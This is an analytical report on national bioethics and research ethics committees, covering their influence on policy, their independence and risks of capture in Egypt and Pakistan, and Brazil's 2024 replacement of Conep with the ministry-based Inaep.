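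Official measures rarely capture whether a committee's advice influences policy. A committee can publish opinions that no minister reads, or change a law through a phone call without publishing anything. The Pan American Health Organization's *Regional assessment of national research ethics systems* (2025) has indicators for whether a country has a law on research ethics, a national body to oversee its review committees, policies on training and research integrity, and a rule that trials must be registered. A country could meet all of them even if its ministers ignored all the ethical advice they received.

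The committees' own reports of their influence are not much better evidence. In the 2018 survey, committees reported a median of one contribution to a law and one to a policy, but a letter about a bill may count as a contribution even if parliament ignored it. In Koporc and colleagues' survey of European council members and staff, 28 of 43 agreed that decision-makers took their council's opinions into account when relevant, according to the paper's table (its text gives 35). These respondents are not neutral judges of their own councils, and Koporc and colleagues acknowledge that their survey could not measure impact.

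The claim, sometimes made, that ethics committees have little effect in practice is "empirically untested", according to Pykett, Antanavičiūte and colleagues (2026) in *Ethics-policy advisory ecosystems*. They interviewed 60 advisers and civil servants in Australia, Germany and Britain, all rich countries, to learn how governments use ethics advice.

Pykett and colleagues describe the effects ethics committees can have, which range from symbolic to procedural. The effect is symbolic if a government mentions its committee to make a decision look respectable but would have made the same decision anyway. It is procedural if the committee's involvement changes how the government makes decisions, for instance by adding a public hearing. Some scholars they cite think the main purpose of these bodies is legitimation. A committee that only lends respectability may still publish a lot and have good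 access to ministries.

To show that advice changed a policy, a researcher would have to do roughly the following:

1. find the recommendation and its date;
2. find out what the government planned before then, from a draft bill, a budget or a minister's speech;
3. check whether the final decision moved from that plan towards the recommendation;
4. look for other causes, such as a court ruling, a scandal or a condition set by a foreign donor;
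5. check whether hospitals, companies or officials then did what the new rule required.

A law that matches a committee's recommendation may not be a result of it. Suppose a committee recommends that sponsors insure everyone who takes part in a clinical trial, and a law passed a year later requires this. If the ministry's draft already contained that clause before the committee met, the committee changed nothing. The case for influence is strong if the ministry added the clause a week after the report came out, unless a court had just awarded damages to an injured volunteer, since that ruling could also explain the change.

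This method misses plans that a minister quietly drops because the committee would object, since no document records the decision. The most respected committees may therefore look less influential than they are. Failures are also hard to document, because ministries seldom record the advice they ignore. A rare exception came in the early 1980s, when Congress required American federal agencies to reply to the advice they received. A similar rule would cost a middle-income country very little and would create a record of the advice its ministries rejected.

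Gefenas and Lukaseviciene say critics set impossible standards when they fault committees' reports for having no measurable impact or no definitive answer, since the committees have no legal power and the questions have no clear solutions. That defense is fair for an opinion on the moral status of embryos, but less convincing when a committee has asked for something specific, such as trial insurance, because anyone can look up whether the law now requires it.

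### From a national rule to Mexican hospitals

Mexico, an upper-middle-income country, is one of the better places to see how a national ethics policy is put into practice. Its National Bioethics Commission gained technical and operational autonomy under the health ministry in 2005, and its task was to promote bioethics and write guidelines. In 2011 legislators amended the General Health Act to require hospitals to set up bioethics committees that help doctors and families with hard decisions, such as those about end-of-life care. Institutions that do research on people also had to have research ethics committees. The commission took the lead in putting these rules into effect.

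The change reached hospitals. In late 2014, 85% of the 262 hospitals run by IMSS, the social security institute, answered a survey and reported 150 active bioethics committees. By 2016, 712 hospitals across the country had a committee.

Of the roughly 223 IMSS hospitals that replied, about a third had no active committee almost three years after the law changed. Hospitals followed the Act's membership rule much less often than they set up committees. The Act treats representatives of patients or other users of health services as indispensable members, but hospitals reported lay people on only seven of the 150 committees, and doctors and managers dominated the rest.

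Mexico is therefore good evidence that a national commission with a legal role can help to spread an institution, but weaker evidence that the commission's advice influenced legislators. The dates would be the same if the health ministry had thought of the reform by itself. Only the commission's proposals and the ministry's drafts from before 2011 could show which explanation is right.

### Speed and visibility during COVID-19

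The pandemic was an unusually hard test of how quickly committees could give advice. In early 2020 governments suddenly had to decide who should get a ventilator, how long to keep families out of care homes and whether to track people's phones. A committee that took a year over each opinion would have been too late to influence these decisions.

Committees in France, Germany, Greece, Britain, Austria and Luxembourg published advice on COVID-19 in March 2020, soon after the WHO declared an international emergency on 30 January. Takagi and Inoue (2026), in *Activities of national bioethics committees during the COVID-19 pandemic*, looked at 43 committees, nearly all in the mostly rich member countries of the OECD. Twenty-two of them published 108 documents on the pandemic, half of these in 2020. Vaccination was the most common subject, with 40 documents, and their number peaked in the first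 half of 2021, when many countries were rolling out vaccines.

The other 21 committees, almost half, published nothing on the pandemic. Even those of wealthy countries such as Japan and Singapore were among them, possibly because their work centres on biotechnology. Takagi and Inoue could not establish whether governments had used the advice of the committees that did publish.

The researchers didn't study poorer countries because they assumed that committees in richer ones would be more active. They also left out Colombia, whose council was meeting about once a month at the time, because WHO's list of committees was out of date and didn't include it.

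The best general evidence for low- and middle-income countries is a remark by Köhler and colleagues that many committees there were less visible than European ones. They base this on an online discussion that UNESCO held in May 2020 and on the lack of information on the committees' websites. Their remark is plausible because the committees have so few staff, but advice given by telephone or on local radio would not appear on a website. Latin American committees did produce joint advice on research during the pandemic, after UNESCO brought them together in a network.

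Poorer countries also could not simply borrow the published advice. Only eight of the 108 documents that Takagi and Inoue collected dealt with ethical questions between countries, such as the fair supply of vaccines to low-income countries, and only two were wholly about them. A committee in Ghana could learn from a German opinion how to rank patients for intensive care, but would find little on what to do when rich countries had bought most of the vaccine.

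Bodies that review research had a better record in at least two Latin American countries. *Preparing ethical review systems for emergencies* reports examples from participants at a meeting in Lisbon. Brazil quickly adopted a national plan that sent all clinical trials of COVID-19 treatments and vaccines to national review without the usual local review first. Panama also began by reviewing all COVID-19 studies centrally, then delegated some as it gained experience.

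These accounts come from people involved in ethics review, who had reason to pick successes. But the change is easy to verify because applications took a new route. Researchers already had to obtain ethics approval, so the change also needed much less persuasion than an opinion on lockdowns or vaccines would have.

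## How independent are the committees, and who captures them?

Most national bioethics committees depend on their governments for members and money. Capture is much harder to establish. Researchers and committee members have described several ways a ministry, a profession or a funder could sway a committee's decisions, but have rarely documented a decision that changed as a result.

A committee is independent if it can publish an unwelcome conclusion without being penalized. That depends on who appoints and removes its members, who controls its money and staff, and whether it can choose its own topics and publish without permission. The 2018 survey by Köhler and colleagues covers about half of these factors.

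| Component | What can go wrong | What the 87 committees reported |
|---|---|---|
| Appointment | A minister picks people who already agree | Government appoints the members of 61 (70%) and the chair of 41 (47%) |
| Removal | Members who object lose their seats | No figure |
| Budget | Money dries up after an unwelcome opinion | Government funds 56 (64%) |
| Secretariat and premises | The staff who prepare the papers answer to a ministry | Government pays the secretariat directly in 42 of 79 (53%) and provides premises for 46 of 87 (53%) |
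| Topics and publication | The committee must avoid or sit on awkward subjects | No figure, but 15 (17%) work under direct government oversight |

Only 35 of the 87 committees (40%) expressed no concern about their independence. The question used a four-point scale, so some of the others may have seen only a slight problem. The committees were also assessing themselves, and one made up of contented civil servants might see no problem.

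The lack of a figure on the removal of members is a serious gap. In many countries the government appoints judges, who can still rule against it because they are hard to dismiss. Similarly, committee members chosen by a minister for a fixed term may be freer than members who come from universities but can be dismissed at any time.

### When is "capture" a fair word?

Calling a committee captured is a serious accusation. It requires evidence that one of the committee's decisions departed from the public interest, that someone benefited from that decision, and that the beneficiary had a way to influence the committee.

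Suppose a committee approves a trial that gives some patients a placebo although a working drug is available. The sponsor benefits because placebo trials are often quicker and cheaper. If the sponsor also funds the chair's research department, it has a possible way to influence the committee. Without such a link, the approval may be an honest mistake. If the trial was justified, the chair still had a conflict of interest, but the public lost nothing. Capture is a steady tendency, so one bad approval wouldn't prove it.

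The hardest part of proving capture is usually showing that a committee departed from the public interest. Committees seldom publish their reasons, and a poor country may sensibly accept a trial that a rich one would turn down, for example because it brings a clinic to a district without one. Companies can also get what they want without capturing a committee, by lobbying lawmakers to reduce its powers, as they did in Brazil.

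### The host ministry and Egypt's security services

Ministries have had a strong presence on these committees from the start. In the data behind *Status of national research bioethics committees in the WHO African region*, health ministry staff sat on 16 of 18 committees. Officials know the health system, so their presence isn't suspicious in itself.

A ministry can also disable a committee by not appointing members. South Africa's health ministry failed to reappoint the national council for health research ethics during the first waves of COVID-19. *Exploring views of South African research ethics committees on pandemic preparedness* reports that one chair of a local review committee said there was nobody to fall back on if a problem arose. Another chair thought the ministry had signalled that it didn't care about ethical standards. The failure to reappoint looks like neglect, since nobody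 obviously benefited, but a ministry that wanted to avoid scrutiny could do the same.

In Egypt, the security services have a formal role. The Official Gazette's *Law No. 214 for Year 2020* (2020) set up a Supreme Council that is in effect a national research ethics committee. The council makes the final decision on trials of drugs and devices that leading foreign regulators haven't yet approved. The defence ministry, the interior ministry and the General Intelligence Agency each nominate one of its 15 members. The prime minister picks the chair from the members and appoints the secretary general. Members serve four years, renewable once, and the article on membership has no rule about removing them.

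The council must also ask for the intelligence agency's opinion on any study with a foreign partner, and researchers must let the agency inspect their data. National security must be considered before human samples enter or leave the country.

An earlier bill was stricter. Al-Monitor (2020) reports that the version parliament passed in 2018 would have required researchers to get prior approval from several bodies, including the intelligence service, and that President Abdel Fattah al-Sisi sent it back. The final law requires only that the agency be asked for its opinion, and no reply within 60 days counts as acceptance. It is unclear whether the council may overrule a negative opinion, but it seems unlikely to try, because its chair and secretary general owe their posts to the prime minister.

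Matar and Silverman (2022), in *Ethical Analysis of Egypt's Law Regulating Clinical Research*, criticise the law for not requiring the council to be independent and for having no rules on conflicts of interest. The law also doesn't require researchers to tell participants that an intelligence agency may see their data. But Matar and Silverman give an innocent reason for the defence and interior ministries' seats on the council. These ministries run army and police hospitals where trials take place, and the law puts those hospitals under the same scrutiny as civilian ones. The Supreme Council for Medical Research Ethics' *List of Registered CREs* (2026) does include an air force hospital, but military and police hospitals don't explain why the intelligence agency has a seat.

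Checking a law against general principles can easily miss such problems. Martin, Ancillotti and colleagues (2024), in *A comparative ethical analysis of the Egyptian clinical research law*, gave Egypt the same mark for independent review as France, Sweden and the European Union, despite their concerns about the reviewers' impartiality. Their scale showed only whether a law met the principle.

Egypt's law, which the Egyptian Drug Authority's *Guideline for Good Regulatory Oversight of Clinical Trials* (2026) still tells applicants to follow, gives the security services an obvious way to influence the council, and they could plausibly benefit. But none of these sources documents a decision in which the council put the services' interests above those of patients or the public, so it would be premature to call the council captured. Drug companies are unlikely to benefit, since security checks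 tend to slow their trials.

### Doctors and researchers

The fullest account of the other channels comes from Pakistan, where several reviewers have discussed them openly. The health ministry set up the National Bioethics Committee as an advisory body in 2004, on the recommendation of the country's medical research council, according to Dawn's *National Bioethics Committee set up* (2004). A sub-committee, the National Bioethics Committee for Research, reviews individual studies, including all internationally funded ones. Both are based at the Health Research Institute, part of the government's National Institutes of Health (NIH). According to NIH Pakistan, the institute's tasks include funding health research, so it both houses the ethics reviewers and pays for some research.

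Almost every national committee includes doctors (85 of the 87 in the WHO survey), and judging a drug trial would be difficult without them. The risk comes from reviewers who share an employer or career interests with the applicants, as it would on an AI council that included company staff.

*Situation analysis of research ethics governance in Pakistan* (Jafarey, Shekhani and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 19 research institutions, 18 of which had a working ethics committee. All 18 committees included doctors, but only six had a lay member and only five had an ethicist. The head of the institution chaired eight of the committees, all in the public sector. A hospital director stands to gain money and prestige from a large trial, and junior colleagues on the committee may hesitate to vote against the person who decides on their promotion.

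One respondent recalled that the head of an institution had pushed for approval of a project funded by a drug company. This is the closest Pakistan comes to a documented case of capture, because it identifies both who stood to benefit and who applied the pressure. But Jafarey and colleagues don't report whether the committee gave in or whether there was anything wrong with the project. Fourteen of the 18 respondents recalled no outside pressure, and 15 said their committee had rejected proposals. Respondents may have been reluctant to admit to pressure at their own workplace, so the true number of such cases could be higher.

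The national review committee, the National Bioethics Committee for Research, has similar ties to the research world. It lists the vice chancellor of Dow University of Health Sciences in Karachi as its chair in 2026, and Dow's researchers submit projects to it. That conflict of interest needs managing, but it isn't evidence of favouritism. The committee raised a long list of objections to a Dow genetics project in January 2025, under a previous chair.

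### Foreign research money

In 2026 the Centre of Biomedical Ethics and Culture, also in Karachi, published *Reflections from Ethics Reviewers of Research in Pakistan*, a set of interviews with four people who had served on the national review committee. Aasim Ahmed, who chaired the committee from 2010 to 2018, says foreign-funded research is welcomed "because it brings in money". He has joked to colleagues that ethics review feels like "an economics meeting".

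Aamir Jafarey, a member from 2014 to 2021 and lead author of the 2023 survey, describes the bargaining problem behind this. If an institution refuses a funder's terms, it loses the grant, and the funder can take the study to another institution on the same terms. Jafarey wants institutions to agree on a common position. A national committee has more bargaining power because every internationally funded study in the country is supposed to pass through it, but a funder can still choose another country.

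Much of what the reviewers complain about happens before an application reaches them. Donors decide which diseases to fund research on, so researchers keep returning to the same communities with similar questions, while malnutrition and dirty water attract little money. A committee could judge every proposal honestly and still approve research that, taken together, mainly suits foreign donors. Ahmed isn't sure the committee ever had a mandate to set national priorities.

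The committee's records don't suggest that it approves foreign-funded projects without scrutiny. Saima Perwaiz Iqbal, its chair from 2019 to 2026, told CBEC that it had become much more critical of external funding, and the National Bioethics Committee for Research's *Minutes of the NBC-R meeting held on 07-01-2025* (2025) and those of the following weeks support her account. Between 7 January and 11 February 2025, the committee discussed 15 projects, approved three immediately, and had questions or objections about the other 12.

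Members asked some pointed questions, such as why a trial in newborns with brain injury couldn't take place in Britain, where the condition also occurs, and whether Pakistani patients would get the treatment if it worked. They told two teams studying primary care to name their real funder, apparently the Gates Foundation, on the consent form. Three weeks later they asked why a drug company would own the data from a heart disease study it was sponsoring.

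Asking questions is easier than refusing, however. The National Bioethics Committee for Research has published its totals for 2017 to 2019:

| Outcome | Applications |
|---|---|
| Approved | 185 |
| Researcher stopped replying | 15 |
| Still under review | 6 |
| Already reviewed | 6 |
| Passed to Punjab's committee | 5 |
| Withdrawn | 1 |
| **Total received** | **218** |

The listed outcomes cover every application, and none is a refusal. A captured committee might refuse nothing, but so might a good one that gets researchers to fix their proposals before it decides. Some of the 15 researchers who stopped replying may also have given up after difficult questions, which would have the same effect as a refusal. Separate figures for foreign-funded and domestic projects would be more useful. If the committee approved foreign-funded studies faster and with fewer changes, even though they were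 no better designed, that would be evidence of capture.

Some foreign-funded studies may never reach the committee. Jafarey and colleagues mention anecdotal evidence that researchers published such studies without the required national review. At the time the committee relied mainly on one member of staff, who could hardly have tracked down every missing application. To close this gap, the newer *Regulatory Framework for the Registration of Institutional Ethical Review Boards*, by Bashir, Murad and colleagues, makes it an offence for a local committee to bypass national rules on a foreign sponsor's instructions. But the text has a blank where the final appeal body should be named.

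Most of this evidence comes from a small group of insiders. Jafarey and his co-author Sualeha Shekhani work at the centre that published the interviews, and both have sat on the national committee. They are well placed to know how it works and have little reason to invent embarrassing stories about money. But their accounts aren't independent of one another, and nobody seems to have asked the foreign funders for theirs.

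### Fees from the people under review

Only one committee in the survey by Köhler and colleagues received donations from industry, but 26 charged review fees, which were the largest source of money for 15. Drug companies' money can also enter a committee's budget through these fees, when they pay to have their trials reviewed, so counting only donors can understate industry funding. Universities and charities pay the fees too, so the 26 committees did not all depend on industry.

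Pakistan's price list shows how fees can make a committee dependent. The National Bioethics Committee for Research charges 50,000 rupees to review an internationally funded project and 20,000 rupees for a nationally funded one. Suppose a committee with these prices reviews 30 projects of each kind a year. It earns 2.1 million rupees, including 1.5 million from the foreign-funded projects. If strict reviews persuade funders to take ten of the foreign-funded projects to another country, the committee loses almost a quarter of its income. Even if no one offers a gift or makes a threat, everyone whose job depends on the fees can see that strict reviews could reduce the committee's income.

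A committee that charges in advance and keeps the money whatever it decides has no financial reason to approve a particular project, but it still has a reason to keep its regular customers happy.

Badly designed fees can give a regulator a financial reason to refuse applications. Pakistan's local ethics committees must now register with the national body, for a fee of up to 200,000 rupees. Under Mazhar Iqbal's *Standard Operating Procedures for the Registration of Institutional Review Boards*, an institution that is refused gets no refund and must pay again to reapply. Salaried officers of the Health Research Institute make these decisions, because the national committee's members are unpaid. Appeals go first to the institute's executive director, who takes no part in the original decision but runs the organisation that collects the fees.

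Egypt charges at least 50,000 Egyptian pounds for the Supreme Council's review of a funded study, and the prime minister can raise this to 250,000. The money goes into an account within the state treasury, according to the Official Gazette. This could protect the council's independence if its budget doesn't depend on how much it collects, but the law doesn't guarantee that.

Fees are therefore a possible route to capture in both countries, but there is no documented case of either committee approving a bad study to protect its income. The best evidence would come from a country that has recently raised its fees or started paying its committee from general taxation. If the committee objected noticeably more or less often to similar applications after the change, the fees were probably affecting its judgement.

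### Does closeness to government help?

Köhler and colleagues warn committees not to stay too far from government. Close links can give them privileged access to information, raise their profile and be politically useful. An independent committee may have no influence if ministers don't know it exists.

This is plausible, but the evidence for it is thin. Köhler and colleagues' published tables don't show whether committees with closer links contributed to more laws. Mexico's commission, which worked under the health ministry, helped spread ethics committees through the country's hospitals, but it had the support of a new law.

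Pakistan allows a better comparison because it has two national review bodies inside government, the National Bioethics Committee for Research and a clinical studies committee at the Drug Regulatory Authority. The clinical studies committee can block a trial or halt one already under way. According to Jafarey and colleagues, the bioethics committee collected progress reports mainly for its archive. Both were close to government, but the drug regulator's committee had stronger legal powers, and companies needed the regulator's permission to import and sell their drugs.

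Outsiders are sometimes heard as well. The Egyptian Initiative for Personal Rights (EIPR), a human rights group, published a critical report on clinical trials in 2016 and presented its recommendations to parliament's health committee in April 2018. By its own count in *Launch of the executive regulations for clinical trials* (2022), 85% of its recommendations made it into the 2020 law, though the health and higher education ministries were also pressing for a law. Still, EIPR could publicly criticise the security services' role, which would have been much harder for a council on which those services had three seats.

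## What happened in Brazil when a national committee could block foreign drug companies?

From 1996, foreign companies needed approval from the National Research Ethics Commission (Conep) to test drugs on Brazilians. In 2024 Congress replaced Conep with a body inside the health ministry, which writes rules and hears appeals but doesn't review each foreign trial. The new law keeps most of the protections for participants, but it puts a time limit on the potentially expensive duty to keep supplying a drug free of charge after a trial.

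### What Conep demanded

Brazil's National Health Council, the Conselho Nacional de Saúde, passed a resolution creating Conep, a national research ethics committee that could refuse studies. The council brings together government, care providers, health workers and patients. Brazilians call its role "social control", meaning public control over the state.

According to Ministério da Saúde's *Relatório Final de Atividades do Grupo de Trabalho Temporário* (2026), Conep reviewed complex protocols and those in sensitive areas, such as human genetics, reproduction, research on Indigenous peoples and international research. Brazil's local committees, which now number more than 900, handled the rest. A foreign sponsor normally went to a local committee first, then to Conep, and also needed permission from Anvisa, the medicines regulator.

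Conep applied the council's rules. Under Resolution 466 of 2012, researchers normally had to compare a new treatment with the best existing one, and could use a placebo alone only where no proven treatment existed. After the trial, the sponsor had to give participants free access, for an unlimited time, to whatever had proved effective. A company testing an arthritis drug, for example, couldn't give the comparison group only a placebo, because effective arthritis drugs exist. If the new drug worked better, the company might have to supply it to some participants for decades.

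Companies had good reasons to accept such terms. Hellmann and Guedert (2024), in *The Ethical Crisis of Clinical Research in Brazil*, mention the country's diverse population, the lower cost of recruiting at its large hospitals in crowded regions, and its many patients who get no treatment outside trials. Brazil is also a large market, and its public health system may later buy the drug. This gave the country leverage, which Conep could use by withholding permission to recruit.

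### Did sponsors change their trials?

Conep could complete the first three of the four steps of influence by itself. Sponsors had to tell it about a trial in advance, it judged the protocol, and it could refuse approval. There is much less evidence on the fourth step, whether companies complied.

Even Conep's defenders don't name a trial that a sponsor redesigned because Conep insisted. In July 2025, Outras Palavras published a letter of protest from Conep's members to the health minister. They took credit for exposing bad scientific practice during the pandemic, but identified no company or study. Hellmann and Guedert, who also defend the old system, give no example either.

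There is some indirect evidence that the duty to supply tested drugs to participants after trials had some effect in practice. Anvisa has a programme for this, though sponsors may have been obeying Anvisa as much as Conep. Congress later overrode a presidential veto to put a time limit on free supply, which suggests that the duty cost companies money.

Clear examples may be rare because a company that knows the rules writes its protocol to fit them, and one that can't accept them leaves Brazil out of the trial. Neither choice produces a public dispute. The best test would be to compare the Brazilian protocols with the others in trials that ran in several countries. If Brazilian participants more often got a working drug instead of a placebo, or kept their treatment longer, the Brazilian rules were probably the reason.

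### The companies' complaint

Companies complained mainly about delay. Freire (2026), in *Participação do Brasil em pesquisas clínicas cresce após marco legal*, quotes Lorice Scalise, president of Roche's Brazilian subsidiary, who said that ethics review of a trial at several hospitals could take up to a year. Anvisa began its own review only after that. A company running a trial at ten centres needed approval from each centre's local committee.

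The one-year figure is an upper limit from an interested party, and an average would be more useful. But Conep's members didn't really deny that the system was slow. Their letter blamed some of the criticism on "spurious interests" in the drug industry and the rest on the ministry's online platform, which they said had prevented them from sorting protocols by type and speeding up their analysis.

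Interfarma, the association of research-based drug companies, says Brazil ranked 12th in the world by number of clinical trials hosted in the first half of 2026, up from 18th in 2025, and expects it to reach 10th soon. Senado Federal's *Após lei aprovada pelo Senado, Brasil avança no ranking de pesquisas clínicas* (2026) repeats the ranking and attributes the rise to the new law. Roche plans to spend about 590 million reais a year on trials in the country.

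The ranking is weak evidence that Conep had kept trials away. A country can climb six places because others fell, and a rank doesn't show what share of the world's trials Brazil hosts. Companies may have planned trials in anticipation of the reform, because the law dates from May 2024. But the gain still came very early, since the government issued the detailed rules only in October 2025 and the new national body first met in February 2026.

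The most serious version of the complaint is that sponsors took studies to other countries, and patients in Brazil lost the chance to join them. Neither Scalise nor Interfarma gave a figure for this in Freire's report. A list of multinational trials from which sponsors dropped Brazil, with their reasons at the time, would make the case much stronger.

Hellmann and Guedert doubt that Brazilians lose much when a trial goes elsewhere. They argue that hosting trials doesn't make a country innovative, because companies do most of their inventing and patenting long before the trials begin. They also cite research that found only 60% of new drugs tested in Latin America and approved in the United States were registered in the countries that hosted the trials, and most of those had very high prices. This is a fair answer to claims about national development, but it is less persuasive for someone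 with advanced cancer who has run out of treatments and might have joined the trial.

### From Senate bill to law

Senators introduced bill 200 in 2015, and the Senate passed it in 2017. The lower house approved an amended version in November 2023 and returned it to the Senate. President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva signed it on 28 May 2024 as Law 14.874.

Critics blame the drug industry for the bill. Hellmann and Guedert write that it began "under the tutelage" of Interfarma and Aliança Pesquisa Clínica Brasil, a group that promotes clinical research. Guedert had a stake in the old system because she belongs to a hospital ethics committee, and Roche has a stake in the new one.

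Parts of their account are well documented. Companies openly argued, and still argue, that different ethics rules would make Brazil more attractive for trials. People also move between the regulator and the industry. Interfarma's chief executive, Renato Porto, is a former director of Anvisa, according to Proch's *Brazil's Regulatory Transformation*. This shows that the industry has good contacts, but not that Porto favoured it while at Anvisa.

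Hellmann and Guedert also report that Interfarma paid for legislators' trips abroad. Their source is a 2016 book chapter, and they don't say who travelled or how those legislators voted on the bill.

The claim that the industry steered the bill remains an allegation, because Hellmann and Guedert produce no draft, letter or record of a meeting to support it. Comparing the companies' proposals with each version of the bill would be a good way to check, since word-for-word matches would be hard to explain by coincidence. The bill also spent nine years in Congress, which suggests that the companies had less control than their critics think, or at least met a lot of resistance.

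### What the law changed

| | Under Conep | Under Law 14.874 |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign-sponsored trial | Local committee, then Conep | A local committee, which needs special accreditation if the trial is high-risk |
| Trial at several hospitals | Each hospital's committee had to approve | One committee decides for all of them |
| Time for ethics review | Up to a year, according to Roche | 30 working days, plus up to 10 to accept the documents and 20 for questions |
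| Placebo alone | Only where no proven treatment exists | The same, if the risks don't outweigh the benefits |
| Free drug after the trial | No time limit | Can end five years after the drug goes on sale in Brazil |
| Researchers' progress reports | Twice a year | Once a year |
| National body | Conep, under the National Health Council | Inaep, in the health ministry |

Ethics review should now take at most 60 working days, or about twelve weeks, unless someone appeals. Anvisa has 90 working days, not counting appeals and requests for clarification, and can do its review at the same time. A company that once waited a year before Anvisa started its review could therefore have both decisions in four or five months.

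The change in who decides matters at least as much to foreign companies. Under Brazil's *Law No. 14,874 of 28 May 2024* (National Congress, 2024), the new National Research Ethics Body (Inaep) writes rules, accredits and inspects local committees, and decides appeals. It doesn't routinely review trials, so an approval reaches it only if someone appeals. The committee that decides is preferably the one at the hospital or university coordinating the trial, which may also have the most to gain from the sponsor's money. The law bars committee members with an interest in a study from deliberating on it, but this doesn't remove the institution's own interest.

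Hellmann and Guedert are right about the looser reporting and the risk to independence, but the law contradicts some of their other objections. Article 23 makes the sponsor responsible for compensating injured participants, although they write that the law leaves this unclear. Contrary to their complaint, a committee can also still ask for changes before it decides, but this pauses the review period for no more than 20 working days.

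A sponsor could comply with the placebo rule and still compare its drug with an older, cheaper treatment. When researchers add a placebo to another treatment, that treatment must be either the best available, the one in the health ministry's guidelines, or one that a specialist medical society recommends. Official guidelines can lag years behind the best care.

### The five-year limit on free drugs

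Lula vetoed two provisions when he signed the law. One required researchers to tell public prosecutors when Indigenous people took part in a study. The other let a sponsor stop supplying a drug for free five years after it went on sale in Brazil. Congress overrode both vetoes on 17 June 2025, as Granja and Gozalo (2025) reported for their law firm.

The five-year period starts when the drug goes on sale in Brazil. Suppose a woman with a rare disease finishes a trial in 2027, the drug is still the best treatment for her, and it goes on sale there in 2028. In 2033, the sponsor can ask to stop supplying her. If the company never sells the drug in Brazil, the period never starts, and the company can't use this provision to stop supplying her.

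A sponsor that decides to stop supplying a drug must justify the decision to the ethics committee. Sponsors could already stop for other reasons, for example if the patient recovered, a satisfactory alternative appeared or the public health system began to provide the drug. The limit therefore matters most for drugs that are on sale but that the public system doesn't supply, many of which are likely to be expensive. A patient who loses free access to one would have to pay for it, find an insurer who will, or sue the government, as Brazilian patients often do.

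This is the law's clearest loss for participants. Free supply is still compulsory when the drug is the best treatment for the participant and has a better balance of risks and benefits than the alternatives. But the researcher decides whether those conditions are met, after hearing from the sponsor and the patient. Hellmann and Guedert would rather leave the decision to the patient's own doctor, who doesn't work on the company's trial.

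### From Conep to Inaep

The law left much of Inaep's design to the government. Decree 12.651 of 7 October 2025 gave Inaep 33 members: ten from the federal executive, two from state research foundations, 15 experts and six from the National Health Council. The ministry's science and technology department coordinates it.

The council objected within a month. Its *Recomendação nº 15 de 06 de novembro de 2025* (Conselho Nacional de Saúde, 2025) argued that the secretariat in charge exists to promote science and the health industry, which could conflict with protecting people in trials. The council asked for 12 seats, its own deputy coordinator and a permanent role for Conep in deciding appeals. It also complained that participants had no representation. This was an exaggeration, because the decree reserves one of the expert seats for them.

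The council makes a good point about the secretariat, because an office that wants more trials has a reason to prefer lenient reviewers. However, this conflict of interest does not prove capture.

The change was gradual. Conep kept hearing appeals until Inaep's members took office, and the council's old rules remain valid until Inaep replaces them, except where they contradict the law or the decree. A temporary working group with members from the ministry, the council and Conep managed the transfer. Its coordinator, Meiruze Freitas, went on to lead Inaep. Conep's executive secretary, João Paulo Alves Oliveira, took the same job at Inaep, so the new body retained some of the old commission's experience.

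Inaep held its first meeting on 25 February 2026, where members argued about how to choose the 15 experts. The draft criteria gave extra points for running clinical trials and for work in emerging fields such as artificial intelligence. Several members thought this favoured technical skill over ethical judgement. Marisa Palacios, who had co-written a critique of the Senate bill in 2015, said that one participants' representative among 33 members was too few. She and others also wanted candidates to answer detailed questions about their ties to companies, according to the published minutes (Inaep, 2026).

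At the same meeting, the members unanimously approved provisional rules of procedure. The coordinator presented the case for the rules in *Voto nº 3/2026-INAEP/DECIT/SCTIE/MS* (Freitas, 2026). *Resolução nº 1, de 2 de abril de 2026* (Inaep, 2026) gives Inaep "technical and decision-making independence". Inaep assigns cases to members by lot, so nobody can pick a friendly reviewer for a sensitive case. Members decide on new ethics rules in a full meeting, and the council names one of the deputy coordinators, as it had asked.

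The independence has limits, though. The health minister appoints the coordinator, and the ministry's lawyers checked the rules before publication. Freitas also argued that more predictable procedures would attract research to Brazil. That aim suits a science ministry better than an ethics body, although the law puts participants' welfare above the interests of science and society.

The ministry's secretariat also ran the selection of experts, which ended in May. Maiko Tonini, the official who presented the criteria, works for the ministry and sits on Inaep. He also gave an interview about expanding participation in trials, in the same trade-press series by Proch. There is nothing improper in this, but it shows how closely the ministry has tied promoting trials to overseeing them.

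In August 2026 the National Health Council set up a new commission and kept the old name, Conep. Conselho Nacional de Saúde's *Resolução nº 815, de 13 de agosto de 2026* (2026) gives it 18 full members and 18 alternates, with patients' and other users' groups filling 20 of the 36 places. Conep, which had been Brazil's best-known ethics reviewer, is now an adviser. It can monitor the new system, receive complaints and press the authorities to act on them, but it can't stop a trial. Alexandre Padilha, the minister who approved the resolution, had also approved the strict rules of 2012.

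The Supreme Court may still overturn this arrangement. The Brazilian Bioethics Society and a national confederation of health workers have asked it to strike down the law, and it began judging the case in November 2026, according to *STF inicia julgamento sobre a proteção de participantes de pesquisas* (Fagundes, 2026). The council expects a new round of negotiations if the two groups win.

### What Inaep has decided so far

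Most of Inaep's early decisions concern procedure. In April it explained how committees should count the new deadlines, and in May it issued rules for accrediting them. It also sent committees at Fiocruz, a public health institute, a dozen delayed applications for biobanks, which store human tissue for research. Inaep (2026) has since presented an electronic tool to help committees assess studies that use AI.

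When a trial runs at several hospitals, each hospital may still check whether it has the staff and equipment and can decline to take part. But under Inaep's *Despacho nº 3, de 29 de maio de 2026* (2026), the hospital itself must do this check, and its ethics committee may not. Hellmann and Guedert had wanted the local committees to do it, partly to make sure that participants would get proper care if something went wrong. Inaep chose to leave it to the hospitals, which was quicker. Its members approved the guidance by majority, so at least some voted against it or abstained.

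The appeals are the closest thing to evidence of how strict Inaep is. On 28 May it unanimously refused three and granted one, according to its summary (Inaep, 2026). If researchers appealed after local committees turned them down, as seems likely, Inaep backed the committees in three of the four cases. But Inaep doesn't name the sponsors in the summary, and four cases are far too few to show how it treats foreign companies.

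The same meeting lost its quorum before members could vote on extending a public consultation about biobanks, so the coordinator extended it on her own authority. This did no harm, since it gave the public more time to comment, but a committee that often lacked a quorum would leave more decisions to the coordinator, whom the minister appointed.

Complaints may eventually be more informative than appeals. Officials told the first meeting that people had filed 785 complaints in 2025, 286 about particular studies and the rest about ethics committees. It would help to know how many of those studies had foreign sponsors and how Inaep responded.

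### Punishment or reform?

Brazil may have weakened Conep because the committee had used its power against companies, or Brazil may have fixed a slow system while keeping its protections largely intact.

The law supports the second reading. Sponsors must still compensate people they injure, justify using placebos and supply drugs after trials. An industry that had written the law for itself would be unlikely to have kept these duties. An act of Congress now imposes them, which is harder to change than a council's resolution. If Conep rarely refused foreign trials, companies also had little reason to punish it except for delay. Its refusal rate for foreign sponsors would help to show which reading is right.

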